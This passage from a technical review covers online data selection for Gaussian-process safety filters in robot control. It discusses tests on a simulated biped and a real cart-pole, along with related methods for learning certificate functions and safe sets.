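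These subsets are computed offline, so the method requires a rough prediction of where the robot will go, but a safety filter often acts when the robot is somewhere unplanned. The ρ-gap also evaluates data for a given controller, and the filter has not yet computed its command. Capone, Lederer and colleagues (2020), in *Data selection for multi-task learning under dynamic constraints*, select data even earlier. They simulate possible systems to find the smallest set of measurements worth collecting for several control tasks, which is useful for planning an experiment but far too slow for a control loop.

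Online selection has since appeared in predictive control, where a controller plans a sequence of commands, applies the first and then plans again. In *Choose Wisely*, Näf, Moffat and colleagues (2026) present Select-DPC, which predicts the future using linear combinations of recorded trajectories instead of an explicit model. These predictions are accurate only if the system behaves almost linearly across the trajectories being combined, so each time the solver refines its plan, Select-DPC picks the recorded trajectories closest to the current plan. It measures closeness either directly or after compressing the trajectories into fewer dimensions, and it does not check for duplicates.

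In simulations without noise, Select-DPC stabilised a landing rocket, moved a two-joint arm to its target and swung up a pendulum. The standard method, which uses all the data, failed at all three tasks. Using more trajectories helped up to a point, after which the predictions got worse. Algorithm 1 selects data for a different reason. A GP with a suitable kernel can use distant data without harm, so the safety filter leaves points out only to save time. Näf and colleagues report computation times of 200 to 400 milliseconds for Select-DPC, mostly spent on optimisation rather than selection, which is too long for highly dynamic robots. They suggest trying selection rules based on an information criterion next.

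## Tests on a walking robot model and a real cart-pole, and their limits (2023–2026)

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a small mathematical system, a simulated walking robot and a real cart-pole. They used only the mathematical system to compare the method with other ways of choosing data.

That system has two state variables and two inputs, and its equations are cubic polynomials with random coefficients. The nominal model has different coefficients except in the linear terms of f, which the researchers kept the same so that one CLF would be valid near the target for both. The filter has to bring the state to the origin, and it fails quickly with the nominal model.

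Of the dataset's 180 points, 100 come from a coarse grid of states, with a random command at each, and 80 come from five dense clusters. Every filter in the comparison used 20 points at a time. The filter stabilised the system with points chosen by Algorithm 1, as it had with the full dataset, but failed with points ranked by alignment score alone. At one sample state, ten points from Algorithm 1 made the SOCP feasible, while twenty points picked by score did not.

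The researchers also tried FITC, a standard sparse GP. It failed when the 20 inducing points lay on a fixed grid but succeeded when Algorithm 1 chose them. In this test, the choice of points mattered more than how the GP used them. The test favours Algorithm 1, because ranking by score fails on clustered data like this. It also doesn't test speed, because 180 points are too few to slow the filter down.

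### A simulated walking robot

RABBIT is a two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. It has five links, ten state variables and four motors that can each deliver up to 150 newton metres. The impact of each footstep abruptly changes the robot's velocities. The certificate function is a CLF that measures the deviation from a precomputed gait, and its constraint makes this deviation shrink quickly between impacts.

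In the simulation, the robot had twice the mass and inertia that the nominal model assumed, as if it were carrying a heavy load. The robot completed fifteen steps with a filter that used the true equations, but fell during the fourteenth with one that used the nominal model.

The researchers collected data over repeated walks, using the nominal filter for the first and the learned filter for the rest, as in the cruise-control simulation. When the learned filter's computation time approached the limit, they switched on Algorithm 1 to keep the filter fast. They also varied M and disturbed the robot's state at the impacts so that the data would cover more situations. The final dataset had 12,765 points.

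The filter had 25 milliseconds to compute each command. With the full dataset, it took 238.3 milliseconds on average, so the robot completed its fifteen steps only because the simulation assumed the commands arrived on time. With 30 data points chosen by Algorithm 1, the average fell to 22.9 milliseconds, and the robot again completed fifteen steps.

This average is close to the limit. The standard deviation was 4.4 milliseconds, so about a third of the commands would be late if the times follow a normal distribution. A simulator can pause until a late command arrives, but a real robot keeps moving. The selection time also grows with N, which leaves little room for a larger dataset.

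The step count is fairly weak evidence of stability, because the robot took thirteen steps with the nominal filter before falling. The tracking error is more convincing, because with Algorithm 1 it returned close to zero after each impact, which suggests that the robot could have kept walking.

### A real cart-pole

The only hardware test used a commercial cart-pole made by Quanser. A motor drives a cart along a straight track, and a pole swings freely from the cart. The reference controller swings the pole up and then switches to a balancing controller. The filter has to keep the cart within 0.35 metres of the centre so that it doesn't hit the ends of the track.

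The motor's voltage changes the cart's acceleration, so a certificate function that depended only on position would not respond to it immediately. Choi and colleagues therefore use the CBF

C = −2sṡ + k(s_lim² − s²),

where s is the cart's position, ṡ is its velocity, s_lim is 0.35 metres and k is a positive constant. The expression in brackets measures the remaining room, and −2sṡ is the rate at which it changes. If C is not negative, the room shrinks at a rate of at most k times its current size. A cart that starts within the limit and keeps C from becoming negative therefore stays within it.

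The nominal model was the manufacturer's detailed model, but the filter based on it violated the constraint in several trials. These violations show the need for learning better than the doubled mass in the simulation does, because nobody introduced the model's error on purpose.

The researchers collected data in two rounds of nine trajectories because the filter became too slow as data accumulated. With all 6,957 points, the filter took 60.4 milliseconds per command, over the 25-millisecond limit, and the delay prevented the cart from swinging the pole up properly. With 40 points from Algorithm 1, it took 11.8 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

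The cart stayed within the limit in all ten runs with Algorithm 1, and in six of them the pole was upright and balanced within 20 seconds. The filter puts the constraint ahead of the task, and a video of the experiment shows the pole dropping as the cart approaches the limit.

Ten safe runs are encouraging, but they don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the runs were independent, the cart could still have had up to about a 26 per cent chance of breaking the constraint in each one, at 95 per cent confidence. Choi and colleagues also do not report how often the SOCP was infeasible, so some of the commands may have come from the backup input, which carries no guarantee.

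In another demonstration, a person pushed the pole and the cart still stayed within the limit. The theory doesn't cover this case, because the GP learns an error that depends on the state and the command, and an outside push depends on neither.

### Simpler alternatives and untested parts

The cart-pole test shows that 40 well-chosen points are enough, but a simpler method might have worked too. Suppose that everything except the full-data GP computation takes 11.8 milliseconds, a generous allowance because it includes the selection. If the remaining time grows with N², a filter without online selection could use about 3,600 points, roughly half the dataset, and still average 25 milliseconds. Since neighbouring points on a trajectory are nearly identical, dropping every second point might have reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers do not report such a test.

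The case for online selection is stronger on RABBIT. By the same reasoning, at most about a third of its data could be processed in 25 milliseconds, even if the GP computation accounted for all of the time. But the researchers did not compare Algorithm 1 with any other selection method there either.

The hardware test also doesn't check whether aiming for the estimated safe direction helps, which is a central part of the method. A cart-pole has one input, so w is a single number that multiplies every alignment score equally. Unless w is zero, its value doesn't affect the ranking of the points or which subset is chosen. The test therefore checks whether the filter can work with a few nearby, varied points. Only the two simulations have several inputs.

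The selection rule also ignores uncertainty about the drift, the part of Ċ that doesn't depend on the command. A motor with limited output may be unable to overcome the drift. On the cart-pole, the voltage has no immediate effect on C at the centre of the track, because the velocity term in C is multiplied by s, which is zero there. The SOCP's feasibility at that point depends entirely on the drift and its uncertainty. The problem is less serious in this experiment because the cart has plenty of room at the centre.

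Changing the subset at every step can also violate the 2022 safety theorem's assumption that the functions in the constraint vary smoothly with the state. When Algorithm 1 replaces one data point with another, μ and σ can jump, and so can the command. A digital controller changes its command in jumps anyway, but then the constraint holds only at the moments when the filter computes a command. A cart moving at 0.5 metres per second travels more than a centimetre in 25 milliseconds. A guarantee for the real system would need a margin for that interval, which the filter does not include.

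Choi and colleagues name two extensions as future work. One is to use the selection objective while collecting data. In the RABBIT experiment, Algorithm 1 kept the filter fast during some of the data collection but did not decide what to measure. The other is to handle several constraints. For example, a car between two others has to keep its distance from both, and the direction that is safe with respect to one may be unsafe with respect to the other. Running Algorithm 1 separately for each constraint would take more time and could produce two constraints that can each be satisfied alone but not together.

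### Bad measurements

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, criticise the Berkeley group's papers of 2020 and 2021 for not analysing how the quality of the training data affects safety. They do not cite the 2023 paper, which does examine what each data point contributes. But they are mainly concerned with data that make predictions worse, and Algorithm 1 offers little protection against those.

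The alignment score of a point depends on its state and command but not on whether its measured error is correct. A faulty measurement taken with a large command can therefore rank first. Algorithm 1 then removes its near-duplicates, which are the points most likely to contradict it. Suppose ten measurements are nearly identical, except that one is wrong by 1. A GP with all ten would be off by about 0.1, whereas a GP with only the faulty one could be off by almost 1 and would still give a small uncertainty. The assumption of a valid β rules this out in theory, but a designer who checks β on the training data could easily miss the problem.

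Li and colleagues study a different kind of controller, which uses neural networks to predict how safe various CBF settings would be. They estimate how much each training example contributes to errors in dangerous situations, remove the tenth that contribute most, and retrain the networks. In a simulation with 16 obstacles, the original controller had three collisions and the retrained one had none.

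The reported 35.5 per cent fall in prediction error is harder to interpret. The original networks had 1,050 training examples, and removing a tenth should have left 945, but the retrained networks had 661. That is about nine-tenths of 735, so the original and retrained networks apparently differed in more than the removal of harmful examples. Still, a designer could apply the same idea to a safety filter by screening the full dataset before the robot starts.

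### Where a valid certificate function comes from

The method's largest assumption is that the designer already has a certificate function C that is valid for the real robot. Data can correct the predicted rate of change of C, but not a C whose constraint the robot physically cannot satisfy.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a function for an uncertain robot is hard. They derive theirs from the nominal model, which they assume is accurate enough for the function to work on the true system too. They argue that, because CBFs and CLFs tolerate some model error, this assumption is reasonable when the designer knows how the command enters the dynamics. On the cart-pole, for example, voltage affects acceleration whatever the exact mass. They also note that the most closely related earlier work makes the same assumption.

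This defence is weaker when the motors have limits. A robot with twice the expected mass can brake only half as hard with the same force. The cart-pole's CBF shows how much braking a certificate function can require. If k = 2 per second, for example, a cart 5 centimetres from the centre and moving outwards at 2.4 metres per second has C = 0, which still counts as safe. To keep C from becoming negative, the cart would have to brake at about 120 metres per second squared, roughly twelve times the acceleration of gravity. The function is therefore valid only if the cart never reaches such speeds near the centre. C stayed non-negative in the ten runs, but that does not establish that it would from every state that counts as safe.

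Choi has since worked on several ways to avoid this assumption. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024), Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues train a neural network to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe commands directly. At each state the network outputs a vector a and a number b, and the filter accepts a command u if a·u ≥ b. The method needs neither a certificate function nor a nominal model.

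One version learns from labelled examples. The researchers pick a state and a command, hold the command for a short time and check whether the system is still inside a known safe set. This version doesn't need a certificate function, but someone has to find a set in which the system can remain indefinitely. For their simulated cart-pole, the researchers designed the set by hand and checked it with random simulations. The filter then had no violations.

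The other version uses reinforcement learning and needs no such set. It had some violations on the cart-pole, but far fewer than a standard safe reinforcement learning method. On a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, it did about as well as that method. Lavanakul and colleagues still consider certificate functions important for verifying safe sets.

### Computing the safe set from data

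Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a more direct approach that computes the safe set itself. It works backwards in time on a grid of states to produce a value function that is nonnegative wherever the system can stay safe. The calculation uses the dynamics only through the Hamiltonian, H(x, p), where p is the gradient of the value function. H(x, p) is the largest value of p·ẋ that any command can achieve at state x.

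Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, replace H with a lower bound computed from measurements:

Ĥ(x, p) = maxᵢ (p·vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖‖p‖).

Each vᵢ is the rate of change of the state that the researchers recorded at xᵢ. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the dynamics can vary from one state to another. For example, if p has length 1, L = 2, and p·vᵢ is 0.5 at a recorded point 0.1 away, the same command gives a dot product of at least 0.3 at the current state. Because Ĥ never exceeds H, the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

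They tested a version of this on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. They started from a small region where a backup controller was known to work, then alternated between flying inside the current safe set and enlarging it with the new data. After 20 rounds the computed set covered 51.6 per cent of the true safe set, and no flight left the safe region. They cut the data from 43,000 points to 4,294 by keeping only those that determined Ĥ somewhere on the grid.

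The aircraft model had only three state variables, but its grid had nearly a million points and each round took about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card. With 50 grid points per variable, RABBIT's ten variables would require about 10¹⁷ points. This approach could therefore supply certificate functions for small systems, but not for the walking robot, which most needs fast data selection. It also requires a valid L, which is hard to establish from data.

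*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Choi, removes the need for the Lipschitz constant L by using a Gaussian process. On a random polynomial system with two state variables and 50 data points, the method recovered 92.4 per cent of the true safe set with one common kernel and 57.0 per cent with another. The version with a Lipschitz constant recovered 11.4 per cent, even though the researchers calculated the constant from the true dynamics.

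Oh and colleagues choose β by drawing random functions from the GP and measuring how far they stray from the mean. This gave values between 4.1 and 4.4 for a 10 per cent risk of error, compared with at least 470 from the 2021 formula in the pendulum example. The smaller values depend on a different assumption, that the true dynamics are themselves a random draw from the GP. The data were also free of noise. In the polynomial test, they calibrated β on only 10,000 of the 100 million state-command combinations on their grid, so their theorem does not strictly cover that result, although every computed set lay inside the true one.

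### When a valid certificate function is not enough

A filter can also satisfy a valid constraint and still cause problems in parts of the state that the constraint does not cover. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) study this in their paper *When are safety filters safe?* In one simulation, the filter must keep a pole within 60 degrees of upright by moving the cart beneath it. It succeeds, but the cart keeps drifting along the track.

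The researchers derive conditions under which the whole state can remain bounded. Roughly, the designer must be able to stabilise the remaining variables using only commands that satisfy the safety constraint. In the cart-pole simulation, a controller designed for this purpose stopped the drift when the constraint allowed C to change quickly, but not when it forced C to change slowly. In a simpler linear example, one variable grows without limit if it starts out positive, whichever of the allowed commands is used. The researchers conclude that a designer should not use the filter in that case.

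Their analysis assumes exact equations and unlimited inputs, so it does not directly apply to the learned filter, but the same question arises for any robot that uses the filter. In the 2023 hardware test, the constraint applied to the cart, and the pole was free to fall, which did no harm. On a robot that carries a load or walks among people, the designer would have to check what else could fail as a result of the filter enforcing its one constraint.
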